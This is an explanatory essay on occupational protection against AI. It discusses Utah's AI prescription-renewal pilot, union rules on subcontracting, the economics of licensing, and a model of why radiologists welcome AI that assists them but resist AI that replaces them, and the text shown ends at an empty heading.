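# Does protecting occupations from AI serve or harm the wider public?

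## What occupational protection is, and which public interests it touches

Occupational protection is any rule, contract or practice that reserves work for people in an occupation. Examples include medical licences and union contracts that stop employers from giving members' work to outsiders. For most of their history, such rules kept other people out of the work. Now that AI systems can do parts of it, the same rules also keep out software, and professional bodies, unions and legislators are writing new ones with AI in mind. Critics say this protection raises prices and delays benefits to the public. Defenders mostly answer that the rules keep people safe, though some argue that ordinary people keep some influence in a society that still needs human workers.

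In a dispute that began in Utah in 2026, both sides claim to speak for the public. That January, the state allowed Doctronic, a health-technology company, to use AI to renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The patient answers a chatbot's questions, and the system looks up the existing prescription in a national pharmacy database, then either sends a renewal to the pharmacy or passes the patient to a doctor (Perrone, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). IT Brief UK reported an early price of $4 per renewal for a list of 190 common medicines. Utah law reserved this work for licensed prescribers, so officials had to make exceptions to rules on professional licensure, scope of practice and telehealth prescribing, among others (Fierce Healthcare, *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*).

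The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the scheme only once it was running. On 20 April, eleven of its fourteen members asked the state to suspend the scheme immediately. They wrote that their task is to protect the public, and that "financial motivations" had overridden this duty. They argued that every refill needs a fresh clinical judgement, and that a patient who keeps refilling without one may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years.

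The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), two officials replied that a physician was still approving every renewal. The state would move to review soon after the prescription goes out, and later to random samples, only if the system proved safe. On the question of money, they wrote that the state had no motive "other than determining the best public policy for Utahns". The state hoped to reduce missed doses and spending, as the department had announced in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

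Adam Meier, of the pro-AI Cicero Institute, told Perrone that the resistance came from "economic interests" and worry about jobs. This is a charge of protectionism, which means that a rule exists to benefit people in the occupation at others' expense. Because the charge may be true or false of a given rule, it helps to have a neutral name for the rule itself.

Utah has gone further by letting AI issue first prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a second company, Nolla Health, whose system prescribes acne creams. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the system prescribes alone and a physician reviews each day's decisions afterward.

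### Two routes to protection

The Utah board is an example of the professional route, which protects occupations through licences, practice rules and required professional sign-off, usually shaped by the profession itself. Critics call this a guild. All eleven people who signed the board's letter are physicians or physician assistants, but the board only advises the state, which could turn it down. The opening phase of the pilot includes a review requirement, a rule common to this route that a paid professional must check or sign what an AI system produces.

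Unions try to protect occupations through collective agreements, strikes and staffing laws. The Mackinac Center's *Should government unions have the power to block AI?* (2026), by Michael Reitz, describes a current case in Michigan. In May 2026 the commission that sets working conditions for about 50,000 state employees formed a task force on contracting out. Joseph Bellgowan, of the union SEIU Local 517M, argued that when an AI system does work a classified employee would otherwise do, "that is subcontracting". If the commission accepts this, agencies will have to apply the existing outsourcing rules to AI, without a new law on AI. Reitz, whose think tank favours free markets, objects that governments should not judge a technology by whether it preserves government jobs.

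The professional route reaches more of the American workforce than unions do. Rinehart's *Human-by-Law* (2026) puts the share of jobs that require formal certification at about a fifth. Only about a tenth of workers belong to a union, and about 7 per cent in the private sector, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist. A state's licensing rules also bind everyone who offers the service there, while a union contract binds the employer who signed it.

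Rinehart, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, another free-market think tank, sorts the legal privileges of humans over machines by the question each one settles:

1. Who may act. Occupational licences close an activity to anyone without one. A federal court upheld North Carolina's restriction on drone operators on the ground that their maps and models amounted to unlicensed surveying.
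2. Who must be present. American freight trains must carry two crew members, where European countries have gone down to one.
3. Who decides. An AI system may summarise all the evidence, but a doctor must make the final diagnosis.
4. Who controls the machine. Automated systems do much of the flying, and a commercial airliner still needs a pilot and a copilot.
5. Who bears responsibility. Corporate officers must certify regulatory filings.

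None of these rules stops applying just because the software improves. Rinehart's example is a superintelligent lawyer whose client still needs a human attorney to file the motion. But the list includes more than occupational protection. The rule on corporate filings keeps hardly anyone in work and exists so that a court can hold someone accountable. The train rule, by contrast, reserves a whole job. Utah waived a rule of the first kind and is changing a rule of the third kind in steps, so that doctors audit decisions instead of making them.

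### Who organises and who does not

The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation of why such rules survive even if, as critics say, they harm the many more than they benefit the few. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that members of a large group will not act together to further a common interest, even if every member is rational and would gain. Each member enjoys the result whether or not he or she helped, and one member's help is too small to change it. Social scientists had tended to assume that people with a common interest would act together.

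Suppose an AI service would cost 10,000 workers $20,000 each and save 50 million customers $10 each. The workers would lose $200 million in total and the customers would gain $500 million, so the service is worth having if only dollars count. The workers have a concentrated interest, because they are a small group and each has a large stake. The customers have a diffuse interest, because there are very many of them and each has too little to gain from organising.

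Suppose a campaign costing 10 million dollars would raise the chance of a ban by 50 percentage points. Workers as a group would gain by paying for it, since it would save them 100 million dollars on average. Customers as a group would gain even more by paying for an equally strong campaign against the ban, which would be worth 250 million dollars to them. But a worker who gives 1,000 dollars, an equal share of the cost, raises the chance of a ban by only 0.005 percentage points, which is worth one dollar to that worker. A customer who gives an equal share, 20 cents, gets back a ten-millionth of a dollar.

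By this calculation nobody contributes, not even the workers. Ten thousand people are already a large group in Olson's sense. A large stake makes organising worthwhile for the group, but something else has to get its members to contribute. People often leave out this step when they shorten Olson's argument to the claim that a few people with large stakes will organise and many people with small stakes will not.

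Olson argued that large lobbies are by-products of organisations that people join for other reasons, or because they must. Unions bargain with employers, and where an employer agrees to hire only union members, workers pay dues whatever they think of the union's politics. Many American states required every practising lawyer to belong to the bar association. The American Medical Association offered doctors help against malpractice suits and a journal, which 89 per cent of doctors in one Michigan survey received. Once such a body exists, it can levy the 1,000 dollars from every member, and each gets 10,000 dollars' worth of protection in return. Consumers have no comparable body, and Olson cited an estimate that one sixteen-hundredth of one per cent of them had joined the National Consumers' League.

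The company selling the service is one ally that customers don't need to organise. If it expects to earn 100 million dollars, it can pay for the whole 10-million-dollar campaign itself and still make a large profit. Olson's small groups, which "often defeat" the large ones, include firms as well as trades. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, applies this to the AI industry, which he expects to turn market strength into political strength, perhaps before policymakers have learned what rules the technology needs. So the public does not always face an organised profession alone. Legislators in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services, and many such bills follow a Cicero Institute template. The company's lobbying helps customers only to the extent that what raises its profits also saves them money.

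### Mixed motives

Groups with concentrated interests rarely campaign alone. The economist Bruce Yandle called the usual alliance "bootleggers and Baptists", after two groups that supported legal limits on alcohol, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the limits made illegal liquor more profitable. Conversable Economist finds the same alliance behind licences, between some supporters who want to prevent harm to customers and workers already in the field who want less competition. These workers hope for rent, which is income above what it takes to keep a worker or firm supplying the service.

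The dispute over prescriptions has produced a coalition of this broad type, though its members are harder to sort than the name suggests. On 30 July 2026 eleven organisations, including the consumer group Public Citizen (2026), urged the Federation of State Medical Boards to push its members to oppose AI renewals until regulators have reviewed their legality and safety. Other signatories include the AFT, a union with members in education and health care, the National Association of Social Workers, and a group that defends health care for homeless people. Social workers do not renew prescriptions, so any financial reason they have for objecting lies in the precedent. Physicians have a plainer financial stake, and the American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, had written separately in June to oppose renewals without a physician's review.

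The side that supports AI prescription renewals is also an alliance. State officials talk about patients who cannot get an appointment, and Doctronic collects 4 dollars per renewal. Both sides include people who would gain money if their side won, and each has pointed this out about the other. Rejecting any position backed by a selfish motive would rule out both, and Utah would still have to decide whether a machine may renew a prescription.

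A rule's effects do not depend on who wanted it. Alan Smith, who chairs the licensing board, told Perrone that Doctronic's list includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient has since developed a stomach ulcer. Smith's income has no bearing on whether the system's questions detect the ulcer.

Motive does matter in deciding how much to learn from an interested party's opposition. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a profession would oppose an AI service 95 per cent of the time if the service were dangerous and 90 per cent of the time if it were safe. Someone who initially thought there was a 20 per cent chance of danger should raise that to about 21 per cent on hearing of the opposition. The opposition is very weak evidence of danger, so the service itself has to be examined. Critics who treat the profession's self-interest as a refutation are also mistaken, because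 the opposition is not evidence of safety either.

The early figures from Utah are fairly good for Doctronic. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that over five months the system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. After a second physician looked at the doubtful ones, the share approved by at least one of the two rose to 97 per cent. Physicians thought 31 per cent of the system's refusals were overly cautious. But the sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own and so had an interest in the result. The state has begun an independent review. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of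 benefits. A doctor checked every renewal during this period, so the results bear only indirectly on what would happen without one.

### Two public interests

The board and the state disagree about whether the pilot harms or helps the consumer interest, which is the public's diffuse interest in cheaper, safer and more available services. The board thinks it does harm.

The public also has a stake in who does the work. This is the influence interest, the diffuse interest in keeping institutions dependent on ordinary people and so responsive to them. It rests largely on labour leverage, the power people have because others need their work and they can withhold it. The worry is gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. This could happen without any machine seizing power, because employers and governments would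 need people less and so have less reason to heed them.

A single rule can harm the consumer interest and serve the influence interest. If software could process Michigan's benefit claims at half the present cost and with fewer mistakes, but the union's reading of "subcontracting" kept it out, taxpayers would pay more and claimants would wait longer for worse decisions. Yet a state that relies on thousands of employees to run its benefit offices needs them to be willing to carry out its orders. If the government planned something they found intolerable, they could object, strike, resign or talk to a reporter. Replacing them with software would remove one obstacle to such a plan. How strong that obstacle is in practice, and whether it is worth the money, are separate and harder questions.

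Protection can also serve neither interest. A physician who signs a hundred renewals an hour without reading them adds to the bill but catches no ulcers and is hardly in a position to refuse anything.

Olson's argument applies more strongly to the influence interest than to the consumer interest. A customer can at least see 10 dollars on a receipt, but people have no similar record of how much less their government needed them this year, and no trade body represents those who benefit from being needed. The people most likely to defend this interest are therefore those whose jobs are at stake. They will defend it where it coincides with their own, so an association of physicians has little reason to campaign for benefit clerks.

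## What restricting entry to an occupation costs consumers

Most of the evidence on how protecting occupations affects consumers comes from studies of licensing, and nearly all of the data predate AI that could do much of the work. The average American licence requires 362 days of education, one state exam and almost $300 in fees, according to the R Street Institute's *How Occupational Licensing Requirements Affect Access to Middle-Skills Pathways* (2026). These requirements deter some people from entering the occupation, so practitioners have fewer competitors and can charge more. Customers who can't or won't pay the higher price go without.

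### A worked example

Suppose anyone in a town may offer eye tests, and each test costs a practitioner $40 in time and equipment. Competition holds the price at $40, and residents buy 1,000 tests a week. The state then requires a licence, and so many practitioners leave that the rest can provide only 800 a week. The price rises to $50, because at that price residents want only 800 tests.

Each of the 800 people who still buy a test pays $50 instead of $40, which moves $8,000 a week from customers to practitioners. This extra income is rent, since practitioners were willing to supply tests at $40. The other 200 people go without. They valued a test at between $40 and $50, on average about $5 more than it cost to provide, so together they lose $1,000 a week that nobody receives, which economists call the deadweight loss. In total, customers are $9,000 a week worse off.

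Most of what customers lose in this example is a transfer to practitioners, and someone who thinks practitioners need the money more may not mind that. But the example ignores the cost of qualifying for a licence, which would take up part of the $8,000 and make the restriction more wasteful than it looks here. It also ignores any improvement in the tests. The training might have taught practitioners to catch glaucoma, for instance, and a better service would make the restriction less wasteful.

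### Pay, prices and supply

*Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations* (Hartley and Kleiner, 2026) compares surveys from 44 countries, some of which had never collected such data before. The typical country licenses about a quarter of its workers, and the share ranges from 14 per cent in Denmark to 42.5 per cent in India. Licensed workers earn roughly 6 to 19 per cent more than comparable unlicensed ones.

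Countries with more occupational licensing tend to be poorer and worse governed. In an article for ProMarket, Hartley and Kleiner take this as a sign of rent-seeking, because licensing meant to protect consumers should be more common where government works well. They admit that Germany, Australia and Israel are exceptions, since all three are rich, well governed and heavily licensed. Causation could also run the other way, if weak governments use licences to try to bring informal work under control.

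Comparing the pay of licensed and unlicensed workers can mislead, because people who get licences may be more capable to begin with. In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, Kleiner and Soltas (2022) addressed this by using differences in licensing between states. Minnesota, for example, licenses dental assistants, but Wisconsin does not. With survey data on more than 600,000 workers from 2015 to 2018, they compared each occupation in a state with the same occupation elsewhere and with other occupations in that state. Going from no licensing to full licensing raised hourly wages by 15 per cent and cut employment by 29 per cent. The wage estimate stayed similar when they varied the method. The employment estimate was less robust, and fell to about 8 per cent, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when they compared only similar occupations within a state.

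Kleiner and Soltas had no direct data on prices or quality, so they inferred the effect on customers from total spending on each occupation. If a licence improved a service enough to make up for its higher price, customers should spend at least as much on it as before, assuming they can switch to other services. Spending seems to have fallen slightly. Overall, they estimate that licensing removes about 12 per cent of an occupation's surplus, which is the total gain to workers and customers from its existence.

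Customers bear only about 30 per cent of that loss. For every $10 that licensing adds to the price, they value the service about $8 more, and the remaining loss is small enough that it could be zero. Workers bear the other 70 per cent, because higher wages cover only about 60 per cent of what it costs them to qualify. Occupations may still seek licences for their own benefit, because a state that introduces a licence often exempts people already in the work, who then get the higher pay without the cost of qualifying that later entrants bear.

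These estimates cover only occupations that some states license and others don't, so they exclude doctors and lawyers. When Kleiner and Soltas extended the trend in their data to occupations that every state licenses, they estimated that a licence raised what customers would pay by about 50 per cent, enough to make licensing worthwhile on balance. This is an extrapolation, but it is a reason not to apply the 12 per cent loss to medicine.

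Medicine offers better evidence on a narrower question, which is how supervision affects prices. American states differ in how far they let nurse practitioners, nurses with advanced training, work without a physician. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier and colleagues, 2016) used insurance claims to compare prices under different rules. Stricter rules raised the price of a routine check-up for a healthy child by 3 to 16 per cent. Where nurse practitioners had more independence, they earned more and physicians earned less, so stricter rules also shift income from nurse practitioners to physicians. Because all these nurses were already licensed, the study measures the cost of involving a second professional. This makes it the closest parallel from before AI to a review requirement.

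The number of American doctors suggests a larger supply problem. Economists Joshua Gottlieb and Sean Nicholson, cited by Conversable Economist, found that first-year places in medical schools awarding the MD degree grew by 34 per cent between 1980 and 2025, while the population grew by 50 per cent and the number of people over 64 by 140 per cent. In 2025 there were 2.3 applicants for each place. The country has 2.7 practising physicians per 1,000 people, against an average of 3.8 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The count of places leaves out osteopathic schools, which also train physicians. Some rejected applicants would have made poor doctors, but it is hard to believe that fewer than half of all applicants were good enough.

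The economist Janna Johnson reviewed the American research on licensing for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. According to the abstract in Taylor's *Winter 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online* (2026), theory and evidence support the claim that licensing costs more than it is worth "at least in some cases". Johnson adds that licences vary so much, and the data are so limited, that existing studies offer only modest guidance for reform.

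### Why customers might want a licence

The usual argument for licensing is that customers can't judge what they are buying. The OECD's *Competition and Regulation in the Professions and Occupations* (2024) describes professional services as credence goods, whose quality the average buyer can't easily assess before or after the purchase. For example, a patient who recovers might have recovered anyway, and a client who loses in court might have had a hopeless case.

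When customers can't tell who has trained, good practitioners may leave the market. Customers pay everyone the same, so a practitioner who spends two years learning the work never earns the cost back. Fewer people train, average quality falls, and customers become willing to pay less. A licence breaks this cycle by making everyone train, so customers may be better off even at a higher price.

Mistakes can also hurt people who didn't choose the practitioner, such as neighbours flooded by an incompetent plumber. Kleiner and Soltas leave such harms out of their calculation because nobody can infer damage to the neighbours from a customer's spending. Spending is also a poor guide to dangers the customer doesn't know about. They think harms to third parties would have to be very large to justify licensing in the occupations they studied, but they know of no study that has measured these harms.

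Many studies have failed to find that licences improve quality. The check-up study found no effect, but an earlier version shows that Kleiner and colleagues looked at infant mortality and malpractice premiums, which would reveal disastrous care but probably not a slightly worse check-up. Hall, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Occupational Licensing of Uber Drivers*, had finer measures. Uber sends a nearby driver more or less regardless of licence, so it in effect assigns passengers to licensed and unlicensed drivers at random. Comparing trips around New York City and in Houston, where the rules had been relaxed, the researchers found that licensing had no consistent benefit for passengers. However, passengers can judge driving fairly well, helped by a rating system, while patients are less able to judge their care.

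The evidence on other occupations is mixed. The Institute for Justice, which campaigns against licensing, lists studies of quality in its *Appendix C*. In one, stricter rules for estate agents improved their record on consumer complaints. Another, of New York teachers, found no effect on test scores. IZA World of Labor's *The influence of occupational licensing and regulation* concludes that in many fields there is little evidence of better service.

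Concern for the public helped shape licensing laws. *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) examines the history of more than 250 occupations from 1870 to 2020. States licensed an occupation earlier, and more of them licensed it, when mistakes could seriously harm customers, when the tasks were complex and when the work involved more dealing with people. If licensing served only to protect workers from competition, dangerous work would be no more likely to need a licence than harmless work.

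The same history contains plenty of self-interest. In nine large occupations, the chance that a state regulated the work rose by more than 20 percentage points within five years of practitioners founding a state association. States were also more likely to regulate an occupation after immigration brought it more competitors. Over time, licensing spread to less risky work. States eventually replaced more than half of the milder rules, such as those that protect a job title but let anyone do the job, with full licensing. They seldom repealed licences, so a licence introduced for a good reason can remain after that reason no longer applies.

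### Licences as a source of bargaining power

Some defenders accept that licences raise pay at customers' expense and think this is often a good thing. Pasquale and Vaheesan take this view in *The Uneasy Case Against Occupational Licensing (Part 1)*, written for the Law and Political Economy project, a network of mostly legal scholars who study how law distributes economic power. They argue that as unions declined and employers grew more dominant, limits on entry became one of the few ways for workers to keep some bargaining power and steady pay. Better pay may also attract more diligent people, which would benefit later customers. They deny that licensing distorts a natural market, since every market depends on legal rules about who may sell what.

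Pasquale and Vaheesan ask whether a town is really better off with 100 hairdressers making $10,000 a year than with 50 making $20,000. The comparison leaves out the 50 people who no longer cut hair and the customers who can no longer get an appointment. It also keeps total pay at $1 million, whereas estimates from Kleiner and Soltas imply that licensing shrinks an occupation's total pay by about a tenth, though with a wide margin of error. IZA World of Labor finds that the wage gains go mainly to people who are already well paid.

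The argument about employers is stronger, but it depends on who pays the higher wage. A hospital that dominates the local job market can hold nurses' pay below what competition would produce, and a licence that makes nurses scarcer may restore some of that pay at the hospital's expense. A self-employed barber has no employer, so the customers pay. Pasquale and Vaheesan also object that critics of licensing target hairdressers and ignore highly paid specialist physicians. That complaint is fair, given the figures on medical school places, but it supports more scrutiny of physicians rather than licences for hairdressers.

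### When AI lowers the cost of the work

Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, predicts that AI will make the cost of professional work collapse while the limited supply of licensed people keeps the price up. In the earlier example of the town with the eye tests, suppose software makes it possible to provide an equally good test for $20. If each $10 off the price still brings in another 200 customers, residents would buy 1,400 tests a week at that price. Whether they can get tests at that price depends on the rules.

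| Situation | Price | Tests a week | Rent to practitioners | Value nobody receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence, before AI | $50 | 800 | $8,000 | $1,000 |
| Licence keeps the software out | $50 | 800 | $8,000 | $25,000 |
| Practitioners use the software, with a minimum fee of $50 | $50 | 800 | $24,000 | $9,000 |
| Practitioners use the software and compete on price | $20 | 1,400 | $0 | $0 |

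If the licence keeps the software out, customers pay the same prices and practitioners earn the same incomes as before, but the weekly waste rises from $1,000 to $25,000. Of this, $16,000 is spent on practitioners' time that the software could have saved, and $9,000 is the value of the 600 tests that people would have bought at the lower price. Estimates made before AI could leave out all of this, because they compare a licensed human with an unlicensed human who costs almost as much.

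Under a minimum fee, practitioners who could do the work for $20 charge $50 and their economic rent triples, which is the outcome Lovén has in mind. The OECD lists minimum fees among the professional rules that can restrict competition.

Without such a rule, the price may fall even with the licence in force, because a licence limits the number of practitioners but not the number of tests each can do. If the software halves the time each test takes, the licensed practitioners can do 1,600 a week, more than the town wants even at $20. Competition among them would then bring the price down, and the older estimates would overstate what the licence now costs.

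Those estimates could also be too low because the supply of human labour responds slowly after a restriction is lifted. *Occupational Licensing and the Healthcare Labor Market* examines states that let nurse practitioners work without physician oversight. Employers advertised more jobs and pay rose, but employment grew only mildly because few additional nurse practitioners were available. A company can run another copy of a program within minutes, so lifting a restriction on software could reduce prices and waiting times much faster than lifting one on human workers ever has.

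However, a licence does less harm to people who have an alternative. Someone who couldn't afford a doctor once had to do without, but can now at least ask a general chatbot about a rash. Checking may also have become more valuable. Lovén points out that institutions used to rely on competent-looking work coming from competent people, and that AI breaks this link by making plausible work easy to produce. A customer who could never judge a legal opinion is no better at judging a fluent one written by AI.

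Consumers can still need some assurance of quality even when a job no longer requires a fully licensed person. Lovén suggests narrower credentials for people who run a particular AI-assisted process, audits of the process itself, or a credential whose holder is strictly liable for any AI output they sign. Strict liability would keep prices somewhat higher, because the signer would have to insure against errors. But customers would be paying that extra amount for the risk of the work, and it would fall as the software made fewer mistakes.

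## Why professions welcome AI that assists them and resist AI that replaces them

Radiology has taken up AI faster than any other branch of medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 1,000 medical AI algorithms, and over 75 per cent of them are for radiology, according to the Radiological Society of North America. Yet in 2020 the society joined the American College of Radiology in asking the FDA to hold off on authorizing AI that reads scans without a radiologist.

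*When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care* (Fooken, Kalay and Uyanik, 2026) shows how a profession could welcome AI that assists it and resist AI that replaces it because of how it earns money. A radiologist paid per report earns more when software speeds up the work and less when it makes the reports unnecessary. AI can usually help with a job before it can do the whole job, so the same people may support it early on and oppose it later.

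### How providers gain and then lose

In the model, a case is one service to one patient that AI could help with, such as a chest X-ray. In a review, a professional interprets the result and writes a report for a fee. The provider's margin on each review, θ, is the fee minus the value of the professional's time. If the fee is $100 and the time is worth $50, θ is $50.

The provider's gain from using AI in a case is

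s(q) = B(q) − θx(q)

where q is the capability of the AI, B is the savings the provider keeps because AI helps with the work, and x is the number of paid reviews per case that AI makes unnecessary.

The paper's example assumes that the difficulty of reports follows a bell curve. AI with capability q can assist with any report whose difficulty is below q, and Φ(q) is the share of such reports. To handle a report alone, AI needs an extra margin of capability, δ, because nobody will be there to catch its mistakes. This gives B = bΦ(q) and x = eΦ(q − δ), where b is the saving on an assisted report and e is the number of reviews per case that AI will eventually displace. The paper sets b = 1/4 and θ = 1/2, as fractions of the fee, and e = 1 and δ = 1. With a $100 fee, assistance saves $25 a report and a lost review costs the provider $50.

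| Capability, q | Savings kept | Margin lost | Provider gain, s |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | $3.97 | $1.14 | +$2.83 |
| 0 | $12.50 | $7.93 | +$4.57 |
| 0.69 | $18.84 | $18.84 | $0 |
| 1 | $21.03 | $25.00 | −$3.97 |
| 2 | $24.43 | $42.07 | −$17.64 |

At q = 0, AI can assist providers with half of all reports but replace them on only 16 per cent, so providers gain overall. By q = 2, it assists with nearly all reports, so further assistance can save little more, and it can replace providers on 84 per cent.

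Whether providers benefit from a small improvement in the AI depends on how much it saves them for each review it displaces. At q = −1, it saves them $112 per displaced review, well above the $50 they lose. At q = 1, it saves only $15. The saving equals the $50 loss at about q = −0.19, where providers' total gain peaks. Support is therefore already weakening at q = 0, even though providers still gain overall.

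Providers oppose a tool only if θe is greater than b, meaning that they eventually lose more income than they keep in savings. A tool that takes measurements on an X-ray mostly saves time, so b is high and radiologists may support it however good it gets. A tool that reports normal X-rays by itself has a high e, so radiologists start opposing it earlier.

### The adoption gap

In the model, a policymaker decides which cases insurance will cover with AI. This policymaker, either a public payer such as Medicare or a private insurer, cares about patients, but providers can influence the decision through lobbying, advisory roles or public campaigns. The weight λ measures how much patients count. In the paper's example, λ = 3/4, so the policymaker would give up a dollar of value to patients for 75 cents of gain to providers.

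Patients pay for care through taxes and premiums, so the model subtracts the cost of care from the value of better health. AI goes first to the cases where it does most good, and each further case adds less. Call the patient value of one more case g. Extending AI to that case is worth λg + s to the policymaker, who therefore stops when this reaches zero, at

g = −s/λ

When s is negative, g is the adoption gap, meaning how much AI would still have been worth to patients in the case where the policymaker stops adoption. The gap is $5.29 when AI quality, q, is 1 and $23.51 when q is 2. It keeps growing because better AI displaces more paid reviews, which gives providers more reason to resist.

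With the paper's other parameters, patients at a capability of q = 2 would want AI in about 52 per cent of cases but get it in about 40 per cent. Adoption falls as capability rises from about 0.24 to 2.74, then recovers. Before providers begin to oppose AI, their influence increases its use. At q = 0, they favour AI enough to push it into cases where its drawbacks for patients outweigh its benefits.

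### Reviews that patients would not buy

These figures are based on the assumption that an independent body sets the review requirement at the level best for patients. If the policymaker also sets this requirement, providers can press for more reviews than patients would choose.

Let t be the number of extra reviews per AI case. Each earns providers the margin θ. The first few cost patients almost nothing on balance, because a radiologist looking at the most doubtful remaining scans is worth nearly the fee. Later reviews go to scans where there is less and less to find. The model puts the patients' loss at ct²/2, where c measures how quickly extra reviews become wasteful. The policymaker maximises θt − λct²/2, which gives

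t = θ/(λc)

With c = 4, this comes to one extra review for every six AI cases. At q = 2, patients would want a radiologist to check about 16 per cent of AI cases, but the rule would require about 33 per cent.

The extra reviews make providers less hostile to AI by adding $8.33 to their income from each AI case, and adoption rises from 40 to 43 per cent. But patients pay $5.56 for the reviews in every AI case, including those where AI would have been used anyway. The reviews therefore raise patients' average loss across all cases from $1.38, which came from the shortfall in adoption alone, to $3.18.

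A deal of this kind can still leave patients better off, despite the extra reviews, if adoption would otherwise be well below half of what they want. Reviews can also be a cheaper way to win support than cash, because a review has some clinical value, while a direct payment of $8.33 would cost patients the full $8.33. The paper adds that voters may be less likely to notice the cost of reviews than the cost of cash payments.

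### What the model assumes

These results depend heavily on the assumptions that fees stay fixed as AI improves, everyone knows how good the AI is, and providers are a single organised group that keeps the savings even when AI works alone. If a hospital keeps the money from AI-only cases instead, the professionals turn against AI at about q = 0.07 rather than 0.69. The widening gap also depends on AI being equally able to take over easy and difficult cases. If better AI brings in harder cases quickly enough, the gap can narrow.

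How professionals earn money matters even more. A practice paid a fixed sum per case earns nothing extra for another review but still has to spend time on it. The same model then predicts pressure to do too few reviews, a danger that critics of professional protection may overlook.

Research from before AI supports the assumption that providers influence policy. Fooken and colleagues cite evidence that medical specialties closer to Medicare's fee-advisory committee obtain higher prices, and that political spending by physician groups affects state laws on what nurses may do. They have no new data on AI and do not attribute motives to any organisation. Doctors might oppose autonomous AI because its performance is uncertain, because they find it hard to combine its predictions with their own judgement, or because courts are more lenient with doctors who follow the usual standard of care. Unlike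 those explanations, the model predicts that opposition will depend on how doctors are paid, and will be stronger where they earn a fee per review than where they draw a salary.

A rule requiring professionals to review AI output can start with a good safety reason and remain in force after that reason is gone. Suppose a review costs $100 and catches one dangerous error in every 1,000 cases, and each error would do $200,000 of harm. The review is then worth $200, and patients should want it. If better software cuts those errors to one in 10,000, the review is worth only $20, and a rule based on risk would no longer require it. Requiring review can also make sense as a precaution before anyone has measured the error rate, particularly if someone records what the reviewers find. But a requirement that would stay in place whatever they found may serve some purpose other than safety.

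### Reading scans

The radiologists' objection in 2020 was about reliability, since an algorithm that works in one hospital may fail in another with different scanners and patients. According to AuntMinnie's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*, the two societies complained that research had not established criteria for showing that such algorithms work across clinical sites, and that many published studies had found poor performance in varied patient populations. Oakes (2020), in *Radiologists to FDA*, reported that they wanted more rigorous testing and surveillance first.

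According to Radiology Business, the societies did suggest that autonomous AI could start by detecting undiagnosed chronic disease on scans taken for other reasons. This would probably take no paid reading away from radiologists, as the model would predict, but it is also a safer place to start. A patient loses little if software misses thinning bones on a chest scan that a radiologist is already reading, whereas a tumour may go untreated if software wrongly clears a scan that no radiologist will see. The letter therefore doesn't show whether the societies put safety or income first.

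The best evidence since then comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists based on its risk and marked suspicious areas. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) cites earlier results from the trial, in which AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent and raised the number of cancers found by 29 per cent. In the model's terms, the cut in reading work is displacement.

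*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, published by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues in January 2026, gives the trial's final results for almost 106,000 women. Before the next screening round, doctors diagnosed cancers that screening had missed in 1.55 of every 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group screened without AI. The difference could easily be chance, but the trial was designed to show that AI was no more than 20 per cent worse, and the data ruled out anything above 18 per cent. Screening with AI caught 80.5 per cent of cancers, against 73.8 per cent without it, and false alarms were equally common in both groups. The AI group also had fewer invasive missed cancers, 75 against 89, but the researchers offer this only as a description, so the evidence is too weak to support the headline claim of fewer aggressive cancers.

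A rule that two radiologists must read every mammogram would now be hard to defend on safety grounds, at least in a programme like Sweden's. But at least one radiologist still read every mammogram in the trial, so a different trial would be needed to test whether low-risk mammograms can safely go without a radiologist. The societies' worry about differences between sites also remains partly valid, since all the women were in one country.

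Radiologists demanded less evidence for an older tool that did not reduce their fees. The FDA approved computer-aided detection, which marks possible tumours for the radiologist to check, in 1998. Its use spread after Medicare began paying for it in 2001, although Fooken and colleagues note that large studies found no gain in accuracy. It is reasonable to require less proof when a radiologist still reads the scan, but patients paid for years for a tool with no demonstrated benefit to accuracy. This closely resembles the over-adoption in the early part of the model.

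Researchers in Danish public hospitals have tested, on past scans, whether AI could reduce radiologists' workload by reporting normal chest X-rays by itself. Doctors in these hospitals are salaried, so they don't directly lose a fee when AI does a reading. If Danish radiologists resisted autonomous reading as strongly as American radiologists who bill for each report, fees would look like a much weaker explanation for the resistance.

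Screening for diabetic eye disease shows that American medicine can accept AI working alone. Medicare pays for a system that examines the retina and issues a diagnostic report without a physician's review. In the trial that led the FDA to authorise the first such system in 2018, it detected about 87 per cent of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 91 per cent of those without it. These results are far from perfect, but many people with diabetes would otherwise get no eye examination at all.

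Those patients also bring eye doctors no income, so testing them displaces few paid reviews and may even send new patients to specialists for treatment. As with the radiologists' suggestion about chronic disease, the risk is low relative to the alternative and little income is displaced. Eye doctors' support would face a harder test if the software replaced examinations they already perform and bill for.

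### Prescriptions

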